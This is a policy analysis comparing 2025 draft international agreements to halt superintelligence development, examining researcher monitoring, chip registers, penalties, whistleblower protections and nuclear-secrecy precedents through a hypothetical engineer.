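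The November text drops "whereabouts" without explaining why. The difference could be large for Lindqvist. A verifying body would learn that she now works for a medical software company, but not that she spends every other month in another country. The legal change is smaller than it looks, because the list in Article IX only gives examples of what the mechanisms "could include", and both versions add that they are not limited to these. The verifying body's Research Controls division could restore whereabouts or add a staff list if the council agreed, and it could also decide to monitor nobody.

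Embedded auditors would work in selected high-risk organisations, including former AI laboratories and projects that are hard to distinguish from restricted research. If Harbour Street turned to medical software after the halt, it would be an obvious candidate. An auditor there every day would soon know the 45 specialists by name and notice when one left. *If Anyone Builds It* cites as a precedent the US Energy Department's field offices at contractor-run nuclear laboratories. But those officials oversee work done for their own government, while an auditor at Harbour Street might report to a rival one. Scher and colleagues omit this precedent. Elsewhere they describe how foreign inspectors monitored missile factories long-term under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but those inspectors had to stay outside the factories.

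The drafts also differ in what happens to the information afterwards. Under Article IX, the verifying body should keep sensitive information as confidential as possible when it reports to the council. But Article X of the November text requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China "all information it receives or generates", without filtering or withholding anything. The September draft has no such rule. A state that submitted a list of names under the November agreement would in effect be sending it to American and Chinese intelligence.

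### The chip register

Article V is much more specific about hardware. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips. The register must give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. States must update it at least every 90 days.

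For Harbour Street, an entry might read "Building 2, 6,000 Nvidia H100s in 750 servers", followed by 6,000 serial numbers. If the laboratory wanted to move some of the chips to another city, the state would have to give 14 days' notice. Under the September draft the agency could watch the move, and under the November text the Coalition Technical Body would have to approve it first. A broken chip would stay listed until the verifying body had certified its destruction. But Lindqvist could resign on a Friday and start at a laboratory abroad on Monday, and nobody would have to notify the verifying body.

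States must also report in advance any training run above 10²² FLOP. The report contains the training code and an estimate of the computation, and the November version adds the training data. The report does not have to name the team, but the verifying body may ask for further documents about the run and could presumably ask who is working on it. That might produce a list of names for a declared project, but it would not help anyone find projects that states had not declared.

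Scher and colleagues are less confident about registering small clusters than the 120-day deadline implies. In an appendix, they expect authorities to register clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest would take up to two years. Harbour Street would be registered within ten days, but a group with 20 chips might stay off the register much longer.

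The appendix suggests interviewing AI researchers, data centre operators, hardware vendors and the technicians who install cooling as witnesses in this search. It rates interviews as very useful to domestic authorities looking for clusters of 100 or more H100-equivalents, but only somewhat useful to international verifiers, whatever the size of the cluster. It suggests that international verifiers use them mainly for spot checks. This raises doubts about Article IX, which relies on foreign interviewers to detect research that may leave even less trace than a small cluster.

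The withdrawal clause of the November text shows another reason to concentrate on chips. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either send its large clusters and chip-making equipment out of the country or disable them. The other parties can use the register to check that it has done so. The state would keep its researchers and their knowledge even if the other parties had a complete list of their names.

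### Personnel in the staged plan

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. Their Appendix C describes one hypothetical path with six stages. The plan contains no clear provision for states to declare their researchers during the early stages, though a state could do so even if the final agreement did not require it.

The plan comes closest to a personnel declaration in its first stage. The United States and China, perhaps with others, would track "AI hardware, chips, and AI research" and make limited declarations of what they found. "AI research" could mean papers, projects, laboratories or people, so a government could report either the total number of people working on training methods or a list of research topics. In MIRI's summary of the plan, each country does this tracking domestically, which makes a detailed declaration to the other side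 even less likely.

The second stage is more specific but does not cover personnel. Each year the United States and China would confidentially tell each other the purpose, capabilities and hardware of their most consequential AI systems, and the locations of the data centres. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres and large models they have. In the third stage, the two countries would test ways of verifying how chips are used. The plan includes no similar trial of interviews or employment monitoring, though both would begin with the other measures in the fourth stage.

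The second stage could easily include a headcount like the one in the Biological Weapons Convention's forms. Scher and colleagues mention the convention's confidence-building measures, but only as an example of how states can strengthen a treaty without amending it.

A count of researchers would be more useful if it were taken well before the ban. If a country reported 3,000 frontier researchers two years ahead, the verifying body would later know roughly how many people should turn up in other jobs. If counting began only with the ban, the country could move 200 of them into a secret project beforehand and report 2,800, and nothing in later reports would show that anyone was missing. The early count would not reveal where the 200 had gone, and a government might understate it from the start, but it would have to plan that deception years ahead.

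### Monitoring employment without a list

Whoever monitors Lindqvist's employment has to know who she is, what she worked on before the ban and where she works now. This information amounts to an entry in a list, even if the agreement doesn't call it one.

Suppose Harbour Street closes its training team when the ban begins. A year later, 20 of the 45 specialists work for medical software companies, 12 teach at universities, eight have moved abroad and five have no known job. Inspectors would want to talk to the last five, but the totals don't identify them. Producing even these totals requires looking up each of the 45 people. The eight who moved abroad are also harder to follow if the agreement omits the word "whereabouts", because their old country may record only that they have foreign employers, while their new one may not know what they used to do.

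Monitoring could instead start with employers. Every organisation in an adjacent field could report when it hired someone with a background in restricted research. The verifying body would then see where many of the specialists had gone without needing a master list, but it could not tell who was missing. These reports would also be personnel declarations, and neither draft requires them.

If a list is needed, the domestic agency that Article IX requires in each country is best placed to compile it, since it would already know many of the researchers and could probably consult tax and immigration records. But neither text requires the agency to share the list, and a government with a secret project could remove the names of the people working on it before anyone else saw them.

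The Research Controls division could build its own list from papers and conference programmes. The list would start with thousands of names, since several large developers credit their contributors. It would then become outdated, partly because the agreement forbids states from allowing anyone to publish prohibited research. The young researchers most worth knowing about in 2035 might therefore never have published a relevant paper.

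The United States and China would surely also compile lists of each other's researchers. Their intelligence services have the means, and under the November text both countries are to run independent verification efforts. These lists would be secret, so a Canadian engineer wrongly listed as a weapons specialist might never find out why she kept losing visas.

The most likely result is several partial lists that no state has vouched for, which would weaken any accusation. If inspectors found Lindqvist in an unregistered laboratory, they could not say that her government had omitted her from its declaration, because it had never made one. Both drafts oblige states to assist with the monitoring, and the verifying body might argue that this includes supplying names. A reluctant government could answer that the drafters specified serial numbers for chips and would have specified names if they had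 wanted them.

### How many people are involved

*If Anyone Builds It* puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000. In the November text, Scher and colleagues give the same figure and explain that they reached it by adding up the people credited on six models.

| Model | Developer | People credited |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 470 |
| Gemini 1.5 | Google | 1,135 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 559 |
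| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 199 |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 177 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 168 |
| Total | | 2,708 |

The estimate was then rounded up to 5,000 to allow for Anthropic, xAI and other companies that don't publish enough detail. Nearly half of it, about 2,300 people, is therefore an allowance for staff not named on these lists. A verifying body that relied on the same papers would initially miss roughly as many people.

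The figure of 2,708 is approximate. Someone who worked on Llama 3 and then moved to OpenAI could be counted twice, and companies differ in whom they credit. Baker and colleagues counted 529 contributors in the published list for Llama 3, 30 fewer than Scher and colleagues counted in the same list. States would need precise rules about whom to include before anyone could treat a difference between two headcounts as suspicious.

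The three American companies account for 2,164 of the names and the three Chinese ones for 544, a ratio of about four to one. Different crediting habits may explain part of the gap, but if the real numbers are similar, a named list would expose many more people on the American side. American negotiators might object for that reason alone, and might also suspect that the short Chinese list was incomplete. Google's AI division also has its headquarters in London, so Britain might have to declare many of the people behind an American company's models.

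Scher and colleagues also describe some much larger groups around this core. The table adds a rough estimate of how many interviewers it would take to interview everyone once a year, if each interviewer held two interviews a day for 200 days.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers |
|---|---|---|
| People one laboratory head would trust to build a frontier model with a huge computing budget | Under 150 | 1 |
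| Technical staff of top AI companies | About 5,000 | 13 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 175 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 2,500 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | 25,000 for every 10 million |

The smallest figure comes from a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. The hardware figure is based on the combined staff of ten companies, 896,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with chip design. For the largest group, Scher and colleagues cite the 8 million users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the 4.8 million people who have taken Andrew Ng's machine learning course.

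Two large governments could easily interview 5,000 people a year, and could manage even 70,000. They could not monitor each person in the larger groups, whether or not anyone should try. The feasibility of monitoring therefore depends heavily on what counts as an area "adjacent" to restricted research, which neither draft defines. A narrow reading might cover Lindqvist's team and a few thousand people like them, while a broad one could include every engineer who adapts an existing model for a bank.

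The two texts also define restricted research differently. The September draft restricts any improvement to frontier methods that makes models more capable or AI development more efficient, along with research into forms of AI other than machine learning. The November text restricts only work that would significantly advance AI towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation it needs. On paper, the narrower definition leaves fewer people with a history of restricted research to monitor.

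Both drafts restrict research into better AI chips and ways of making them, so the wording of Article IX already allows monitoring of the people who do it. The notes nevertheless treat monitoring chip researchers as optional, to be included if states will pay for it. They suggest monitoring the semiconductor companies instead, which would be cheaper, since a small group of people could not build a chip factory of their own. Monitoring organisations cannot be relied on for algorithms, because a few people with ordinary computers might be able to do the research.

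### The International Science and Technology Center

Both teams cite the International Science and Technology Center as the precedent for monitoring researchers' employment. The Center dates from 1994 and grew out of the Nunn-Lugar programme, an American effort to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction in the former Soviet states. Scher and colleagues write that it aimed to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs and in contact with scientists abroad, so that their skills would not help spread nuclear weapons.

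The Center is a good precedent for offering researchers work but a weak one for monitoring them. MIRI's summary says that the Center gave scientists "a peaceful alternative to weapons development", which sounds like an offer they could decline. Scher and colleagues use it to show that incentives can work alongside penalties. Neither team offers evidence that the Center kept records on scientists who did not seek its support, that it tracked anyone's movements, or that governments had to send it lists of their weapons staff.

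An organisation that helps people find work learns the names and jobs of those who accept its help, but much less about a physicist who chooses a better-paid post in a secret programme, the person inspectors most need to find. The precedent fits the November wording slightly better than the September wording, since a body concerned with jobs has some reason to record employment but little reason to record whereabouts.

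The Center could still be a useful model for AI if drafters took the incentive seriously. An international fund might pay Lindqvist to work on medical AI after the ban. She would apply in her own name, describe her past research and report once a year on her current work. The verifying body would gradually build a list of names without requiring any state to submit one, and everyone on it would have agreed to be listed. At an assumed $300,000 a year each, supporting 5,000 researchers would cost $1.5 billion annually. However, the list could not be assumed complete, and a government could quietly discourage its most valuable people from applying.

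The drafters cite Project Overcast, through which the United States recruited German rocket engineers after the Second World War, as a second case of paying scientists to keep them from doing harm. It shows that money can influence where experts work. But the United States wanted the engineers' expertise for itself, so the project is a poor model for an agreement in which rivals have to reassure each other that nobody is using such expertise.

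### The objection that tracking invites abuse

A government with a legal reason to track scientists could use it against those who criticise the government. Scher and colleagues concede that parts of their agreement are open to authoritarian misuse, including centralised AI infrastructure, the monitoring of training runs and the tracking of researchers.

Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. If development continues, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If its makers managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled economic and military power, and it might never be possible to remove them. A halt would give societies time to set up institutions that could prevent this.

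They add that governments already have many of these powers. The United States conducts extensive surveillance, including of its own people. It also controls exports of sensitive technology, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. If an agreement does expand a government's power, they suggest limiting the danger through multilateral control, narrowly defined authority and transparency.

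The comparison with superintelligence is a serious argument for anyone who shares Scher and colleagues' view of the risk. It is less useful for deciding how to treat researchers, because it would justify almost any measure that made a halt more likely to succeed. Whether states should record Lindqvist's job, her location or neither depends on how much each record adds to verification and how easily someone could abuse it. Scher and colleagues do not weigh the records in this way. When they turn from the objection to their safeguards, they give tracking chips, monitoring training runs and limiting research as examples of verification, but no longer mention tracking researchers. Existing surveillance also does not show that more of it would be safe.

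The proposed safeguards also conflict with some of the articles. Multilateral control would initially mean control by two governments, both of which would receive all the technical body's information. Narrow authority would be hard to guarantee because the Director-General could widen the definition of restricted research for 30 days on security grounds, which would also expand the group of people open to monitoring. Dropping "whereabouts" would probably protect researchers more than any of the general safeguards, since a government pursuing a critic abroad would find an address far more useful than a job title.

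Neither text limits how long a person may be monitored. Article IX covers anyone who has "previously worked" on restricted topics, and the November agreement has no end date because a halt might have to continue for decades. If Lindqvist left AI in 2027 to teach school mathematics, a verifying body could still be checking in 2050 where she worked. Harbour Street's 6,000 chips would probably have been scrapped long before then and taken off the register with a destruction certificate.

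## Duties, penalties and protections for individuals in the 2025 drafts

Only states would be parties to the September and November 2025 drafts, so Maria Lindqvist could not be punished directly under either. Each state would promise to ban certain research, penalise people who do it and protect those who report violations. These promises would affect Lindqvist once her parliament made them law, and the drafts leave much of that law's content to each country.

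### What researchers could no longer do

Article VIII defines a category of restricted research, which the verifying body's Research Controls division would sort into two classes. Researchers could continue controlled research, but their state would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Banned research, which the November text calls prohibited research, would have to stop. Neither draft gives criteria for the two classes, so a researcher could not tell from Article VIII alone whether a new project would need supervision or be illegal.

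States also must not "assist, encourage, or share" banned research, for example by funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. Scher and colleagues evidently mean this to cover private activity too, since their notes explain that each state should prevent its share of a project that spans several countries, as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Read literally, however, the clause binds only governments, so a private university could teach a banned method that a state university could not. A national law that followed the notes could apply to a doctoral supervisor, a journal editor or an investor as well as to the person who writes the code.

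Neither AI draft expressly requires states to apply their criminal law to their citizens abroad, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. If a citizen continued banned work in a country outside the agreement, their home state would have no clear duty to prosecute them.

The November definition of restricted research is narrower than the September one, except on chips.

| Subject | September 2025 | November 2025 |
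|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes models more capable, or makes AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use | Improvements for general-purpose systems that bring models significantly closer to superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing resources they need |
| Training across many sites | All distributed methods, and methods suited to consumer hardware | Methods that would allow superintelligence outside monitored facilities, or that specifically evade the computing limits |
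| AI other than machine learning | All research | Research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification |
| AI chips | Better designs and manufacturing | Better designs and manufacturing |
| Medicine and other applications | No exemption for research | Permitted and encouraged if the work does not advance general capabilities |

The last row would matter most to ordinary engineers. The September draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies mentions medical technology only in Article IV, which lets the executive council exempt certain training runs by a two-thirds vote. An engineer who found a better way to shrink a frontier model so that a hospital could run it cheaply would probably be doing restricted research under the September draft, but probably not under the November text.

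Even the November text is somewhat inconsistent about what it restricts. Its article covers methods for training general-purpose systems, but the notes say the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for running models after training.

The November text adds a separate rule that training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on a whitelist maintained by the Coalition Technical Body. A method might therefore be legal to study but illegal to use at that scale. Inspectors who found an unfamiliar technique in a large run would treat it as evidence that someone had done restricted research.

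### Penalties and accidental discoveries

Article IX, paragraph 1, requires each state to create or empower a domestic agency. The agency would stay in touch with researchers in areas close to restricted research and explain the rules to them. It would impose penalties proportionate to the violation and severe enough to deter others, and set up a secure system for reporting and containing accidental discoveries.

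National law would have to settle nearly everything else, including whether a violation is a crime, whether prosecutors must prove intent, and whether a failed attempt counts. One country might imprison a researcher for ten years for work that another would punish with a fine, which would give researchers a reason to move. Scher, writing in 2026, acknowledges that the agreement leaves enforcement largely open and thinks prison sentences are plausible.

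Scher informally estimates that criminalisation, if credibly enforced, would cut the effort devoted to frontier research to about 1–10% of its earlier level. The top AI companies have roughly 5,000 technical staff, so this would leave the equivalent of 50 to 500 people at work. Meta credited about 500 people on Llama 3, but the same number of scattered lawbreakers would achieve much less.

The provision on accidental discoveries addresses a real problem, because someone looking for a better way to detect tumours might find a cheaper way to train any model. But neither draft requires researchers to report such discoveries or promises immunity to those who do. If the discovery counted as banned research, reporting it could amount to a confession, and a researcher who feared this might delete the file instead.

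Reporting a discovery would also spread it. The domestic agency would share the report with the Research Controls division, and under the November text it would then go to the United States and China, giving both governments a method the agreement was supposed to suppress. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting American procedures for leaks of classified information, but those procedures deal mainly with secrets the government already holds.

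In a footnote, both drafts make the more radical suggestion that states might explore extending the concept of crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately tries to develop superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". International law holds individuals responsible for such crimes whatever their own country's law allows, so the extension could apply even to a scientist whose government had ordered the work.

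The idea faces large obstacles. States would have to amend the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, because it defines crimes against humanity as acts that form part of an attack on a civilian population. Neither the United States nor China belongs to the court. Prosecutors would also struggle to prove that a researcher had acted at humanity's expense if she sincerely believed her system would cure diseases. Neither commentary develops the suggestion further.

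### Protection for people who report violations

Article X of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It* would protect anyone who, in good faith, gives the verifying body or any member state credible information about a violation. It lists employees, contractors, public officials, suppliers, researchers and anyone else with relevant information. It also covers reports of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, even if those activities break no rule. The November text keeps all of this.

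Unlike the 2023 compute-cap treaty, both drafts would protect Lindqvist if she went to a foreign government that had joined the agreement. They would not protect her if she went only to a journalist.

States would have to prevent retaliation, including dismissal, blacklisting, prosecution, visa cancellation and violence. A non-disclosure agreement would be void to the extent that it limited a protected report. Relatives and close associates would have the same protection from retaliation if they had helped the whistleblower or were at risk because of the report. The promise of asylum, travel documents and safe transit covers whistleblowers and their families but does not mention close associates, so a friend who helped copy the evidence might not qualify.

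Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend or supplement the 1951 Refugee Convention so that reporting AI violations clearly qualifies someone for asylum. As precedents, they cite a 1949 American law that allowed the United States to admit up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 law that provided up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states. Both laws let the United States choose people it found useful, whereas Article X would require states to protect even informants who had nothing more to tell them.

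A whistleblower's main difficulty would be getting anyone to enforce these rights against her own government. Mistreating her would violate the agreement, and the executive council could call for sanctions or require additional monitoring in response. In the September draft, a majority of 15 members could decide to do so. In the November text, the United States and China would both have to agree, so either country could block any measure over its treatment of its own whistleblowers.

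The November text also contradicts itself on confidentiality. Paragraph 2 of Article X allows the technical body to disclose a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary. Paragraph 4, which requires the body to share everything with the United States and China, makes no exception for whistleblowers. If Lindqvist worked in California and reported a secret American project, the body would have to withhold her name from the American government under paragraph 2 but share it under paragraph 4. She might stay safe by using the optional anonymous channel, but she could hardly apply for asylum while remaining anonymous.

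Neither draft clearly protects an informant who took part in the violation. Article X lists prosecution as a form of retaliation, but Article IX requires states to punish banned research. A government could therefore say it was prosecuting the informant only for the research. This gives people who worked on a secret project, who would be the best witnesses to it, good reason to stay quiet. The American financial regulator's scheme handles this better because it can pay people who took part in the wrongdoing. Article X promises "incentives" but doesn't specify any payment, and Scher and colleagues worry that governments may see rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

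### An engineer moves to medical AI

Suppose the agreement takes effect in January and Lindqvist leaves Harbour Street in March for a small company that makes software for reading chest X-rays. Her country has passed a law that follows the drafts closely and adds nothing to them.

She must not do banned research or help others do it. She does not have to register, report her change of job or tell anyone what she used to work on. Her new employer owns eight H100 chips, too few to appear on the register. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a two-week training run would use about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is below the 10²² FLOP threshold at which states must report a run in advance, so the company can go ahead without approval.

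The verifying body may track the employment of someone who used to work on methods that are now restricted, and may ask to interview her. It could also place an auditor at her employer if it considered the company high-risk. Her country's agency may contact her to explain the rules.

Neither draft specifies whether Lindqvist may refuse the interview. States must help implement the verification measures, so her government could make attendance compulsory, but the drafts don't require it to. They also don't mention a lawyer or a right to remain silent, even though a truthful answer about what she did in February could lead to a conviction. Her protection would depend on her country's constitution and courts, and a researcher in a country with weak courts might have no protection.

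In June she finds a training method that cuts the computation for the X-ray model by 30%, and she suspects it would work equally well for large language models. The September draft would almost certainly restrict the method. Under the November text, her research is legal as long as it doesn't advance general capabilities, so she has to judge whether a 30% saving is "dramatic".

A researcher whose company uses her new method for X-rays may ask the Research Controls division whether the method is restricted. Both drafts require the division to answer researchers' queries about the boundaries of restricted research, and this is one of the few cases in which an individual contacts the verifying body on her own initiative. But the division has no deadline, neither draft makes its answer binding on a national prosecutor, and she would find it hard to ask without describing the method. Neither draft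 settles whether her company may keep using the method for X-rays if the division says it is restricted.

Suppose a manager tells a researcher to try a method on a general-purpose model, and the agreement bans that research. She can refuse, because the state has to forbid the work. Article X protects her from dismissal if she reports the instruction, but if she refuses and tells nobody outside the company, she isn't a whistleblower, and neither draft would stop the manager from firing her. An agreement that depends on researchers refusing such work should protect refusal as well as reporting.

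Article VIII restricts improvements, so she may use the training methods that were standard at Harbour Street before the ban, unless they are trade secrets she promised to keep. The drafts are less clear about whether she may teach her new colleagues an unpublished method, because they forbid sharing banned research without specifying whether that includes discoveries made before the ban.

### The nuclear precedents

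Scher and colleagues base their case for restricting research partly on the American Atomic Energy Act. Under this law, information about designing or making nuclear weapons is "born secret" or "born classified", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists unless the government has declassified it. Goodale (1979) explained in *'Born Classified'* that this is unusual because the government doesn't have to show that it had classified the information, or that anyone had leaked it, to stop a publication.

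Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, a person who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Until Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, that person could also be executed. Someone who only has reason to believe that the disclosure will have either effect faces up to ten years in prison.

This section of the American law punishes people for passing information on. A physicist who worked out a bomb design on her own and showed it to nobody would not break it. Article VIII would forbid AI research itself, so the American law is a much better precedent for the ban on publishing than for the ban on research. The American law is also more specific about guilt than either AI draft, since prosecutors have to prove what the accused intended or had reason to believe.

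American officials have applied the law to private researchers more cautiously than the phrase "born secret" suggests. According to Secrecy News (2001), critics objected to the government classifying information that private people had produced. The Energy Department responded in 1998 with a rule that only its Secretary or Deputy Secretary could classify such information, in writing and with public notice. It published the first such notice in June 2001, for a uranium enrichment technology called SILEX, whose owners did not contest the decision. Federal regulations (eCFR) still require one of these two officials to make the decision in writing, and neither may delegate it.

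Scher and colleagues want their Research Controls division to make everyday decisions about what is restricted, as they say a US nuclear agency does. For private research, however, the US rule reserves the decision for two senior officials. They had publicly used this power only once in the rule's first three years. The division would decide far more cases, and neither draft requires it to publish its decisions or gives researchers a right to appeal.

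The law's most famous test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said the information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) granted the government an injunction against publishing the technical parts. The judge found that the law covered publication in a magazine and was neither vague nor too broad as applied to the article.

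Warren's main reason was the "disparity of risk". A mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but later courts or legislators could repair that, whereas a mistaken ruling against the government might contribute to a nuclear war. Supporters of a halt to superintelligence reason in much the same way, accepting some unnecessary restrictions to avoid an irreversible disaster.

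The Supreme Court never reviewed this reasoning. *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that the government dropped its suit a day after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject. Officials then asked the Justice Department to consider prosecutions because they suspected that government scientists had helped the writers. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The notes to *Article VIII* acknowledge that the case left open whether automatic secrecy violates the constitutional protection of free speech. The drafters therefore have the support of one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

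The case is also discouraging in practice because the injunction did not keep the information out of print. Warren took some comfort in knowing that a country needs large industrial facilities to turn such an article into a bomb. A new training method could be more dangerous to release, because people with a few chips could start testing it the same day.

Scher and colleagues also mention American export rules, which limited the private development and use of cryptography until 1996. These rules are a closer parallel in one respect, because cryptographers, like AI researchers, need little more than computers. They show that a government can restrict such work for years, but they are not an encouraging example for an agreement that may have to last for decades.

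### The difficulty of defining restricted research

Warren's finding that the nuclear law was not vague may not help an AI law much. The Atomic Energy Act defines the information it restricts by subject, such as the design of atomic weapons or the production of certain nuclear materials, and a scientist generally knows whether she is writing about those subjects. The November text defines restricted research largely by its future effects, so Lindqvist can't know in June whether her method will "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence.

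Scher and colleagues' own notes support this objection. They would prefer to limit training by a system's abilities, but they use computation as a proxy because nobody can confidently predict those abilities before the system is trained. A researcher with a half-tested idea has even less chance of predicting them than a developer with a finished design. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that it is hard to tell benign AI activities from dangerous ones.

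The narrower wording also creates a loophole for small improvements. If researchers found twelve in a year, each making training 10% more efficient, together they would make training 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1 times as efficient, about the annual rate of progress that Scher and colleagues want to stop. The September definition would cover all twelve, but the November definition would arguably cover none, because none looks dramatic on its own. The November definition would more clearly cover a single large advance such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Scher and colleagues cite one estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

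The drafters could instead ask whether a method would still work if someone copied it into an unrelated field. That test would cover Lindqvist's discovery, which works for both X-rays and language. But it would also cover many ordinary statistical techniques, and inspectors would have to run experiments to apply it, perhaps including some that the agreement forbids.

Scher and colleagues reply that restricting research is normally a bad idea but that a halt cannot last without such restrictions. They rely on the Research Controls division to clarify the boundaries of restricted research and adjust them as the field changes, and on the exemption for specific applications to limit the damage. They also suggest that countries start with research funding and publication, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. In the 2026 paper, Scher still leaves open which research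 to restrict and warns that even well-meaning authorities could harm legitimate work by drawing these boundaries badly.

A flexible definition is reasonable for a regulator that reviews projects in advance, but much less suitable for a criminal court, because people need to know beforehand what they can go to prison for. Neither draft requires public notice when the Director-General uses the emergency power to change the boundaries, so Lindqvist's work could be banned overnight without warning.

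National legislators could reduce this problem by reserving prison for people who continue after the domestic agency has told them in writing to stop. Article IX already requires the agency to explain the restrictions to researchers, and the American rule on private nuclear research requires a written decision. This limit would weaken deterrence, since a researcher could make a dangerous discovery before anyone had warned her.

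## The 2026 proposal that high-risk researchers declare themselves

In June 2026 Aaron Scher, who had helped write the November 2025 agreement, suggested a duty that the agreement does not include. Scher expects a ban on frontier AI research would probably require organisations and individuals who pose "a significant risk" of breaking it to declare themselves to the verifying body and accept monitoring. Maria Lindqvist would file the declaration herself instead of being listed by her government. The idea appears in one sentence of a workshop paper that Scher presents as early work, and most of the details are missing.

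### Who files, and what follows

When a state supplies the list of high-risk researchers, a government with a secret project can delete the names of its staff before anyone else sees them, and the staff might never find out. Self-declaration makes this harder. To hide a team of 12, the government would have to get all 12 not to file, and each would know that they had broken an international rule. But the government could still order them not to file, and they would have little reason to fear a penalty that the same government was supposed to impose.

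The nearest precedent is the British rule on nuclear fuel research. It requires people to identify themselves to their own government, which can report to the IAEA without naming them. Scher instead proposes that researchers report directly to the verifying body. Under the November agreement, their declarations would then go to the American and Chinese governments.

OpenAI and Anthropic would count as high-risk because of their expertise and resources. After a ban they could still run existing models for customers, but they would have to declare themselves. Lindqvist would probably qualify too, even though she now works at a small company on software for reading chest X-rays. She knows how to improve training methods, and her employer's eight H100 chips are enough for a good deal of algorithm research.

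Each researcher would have to judge for herself whether she poses a significant risk. Scher doesn't specify how large a risk is significant, and could hardly do so, because the paper leaves open which research the agreement would ban. An engineer who underrates her own abilities might conclude that she poses no risk, and one who wanted to avoid declaring herself could falsely claim to have thought the same. Drafters could instead base the requirement on facts that inspectors can check, such as whether a developer has credited the person on a frontier model in the past five years.

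Filing would also commit Lindqvist to monitoring from the start, whereas having her name on a state's list would not affect her until an inspector contacted her. Scher names no penalty for not filing. An engineer who doesn't want inspectors reading her work therefore has a reason not to file, even if she does not intend to break the ban. Inspectors who found an unregistered engineer would not know whether she was hiding a project or only avoiding monitoring.

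The paper also does not specify what a declaration would contain. If Harbour Street filed as an organisation, it might have to name its 140 employees, give their number, or state only that it does work close to the banned kind. In the last case, the verifying body would learn about the staff only from those who filed individually. Scher gives no deadline, no rule for people who change jobs, and no way to leave the register.

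Scher considers three threats: secret state projects, established AI companies, and rogue academics or small groups who continue out of conviction. Self-declaration would work mainly on the companies, which generally obey the law and inspectors already know about. A secret state project would not file a declaration, and the rogue academics probably wouldn't either.

### What declared researchers would have to do

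The paper catalogues 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Eight, such as whistleblower channels, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, are for finding or deterring secret projects. Twelve apply to declared high-risk organisations, five check how declared chips are used, and three aim to stop dangerous AI models and methods from being developed or spreading. Scher ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally weighing their costs and benefits. Self-declaration is a precondition for the twelve mechanisms that apply to declared organisations, but it is not in the catalogue, so Scher neither ranks it nor cites a precedent for it.

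Some of the twelve mechanisms concern the organisation more than its individual staff. For example, AI systems would screen a company's code for banned methods, and auditors would work there full time. Scher's precedent for the auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. This is a better precedent than the ones in the 2025 drafts, but these inspectors too work for the government of the country they inspect. The five mechanisms below would change how Lindqvist herself works.

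| Mechanism | Duty | Precedent | Weakness or difficulty Scher mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of research plans | Submit plans for controlled research to the verifying body | American ethics boards for research on people, and reviews of clinical trials | It is inherently hard to predict what research will lead to |
| Review before publication | Submit results before publishing them | The Atomic Energy Act, and a 1951 law that lets the US government block publication of patent applications | Some computer scientists work in public code repositories and would have to stop |
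| Compliance statements | Several employees from different divisions, for example five or more, periodically sign that no banned research is under way or planned | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes company heads certify financial reports under threat of criminal penalties | Ineffective against a highly competent adversary |
| Monitoring software | Use work devices that record activity for inspectors | Software that companies and secret government agencies use to log activity and prevent leaks | Oversight by outside inspectors would be new |
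| Controlled workplaces | Work in secured rooms without personal devices | Rooms for handling classified intelligence, and company checks for secret second jobs | None stated, but it ranks last of the twelve |

Registration could help Lindqvist as well as the inspectors. Under the November agreement, she has to guess whether a faster training method for X-ray software is legal. If she submitted a plan first, the verifying body could tell her, perhaps within hours if it automated the review. She would still have a problem if she found the method by accident.

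Scher thinks registration would mainly prevent accidental violations, but would also leave violators with fewer excuses. If inspectors found banned research, either a reviewer would have wrongly approved it or the researcher would have bypassed registration, itself a flagrant violation. The workload looks manageable, since 50 reviewers working 1,600 hours a year could spend an hour on every plan if 20,000 people each filed four a year.

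The plans would be far more sensitive than a list of names because they would describe the ideas specialists considered most promising before anyone had tested them. A rival government with access to the register could try those ideas itself. Scher warns that the mechanisms in general could leak secrets if states adopted them without safeguards, but does not discuss this case.

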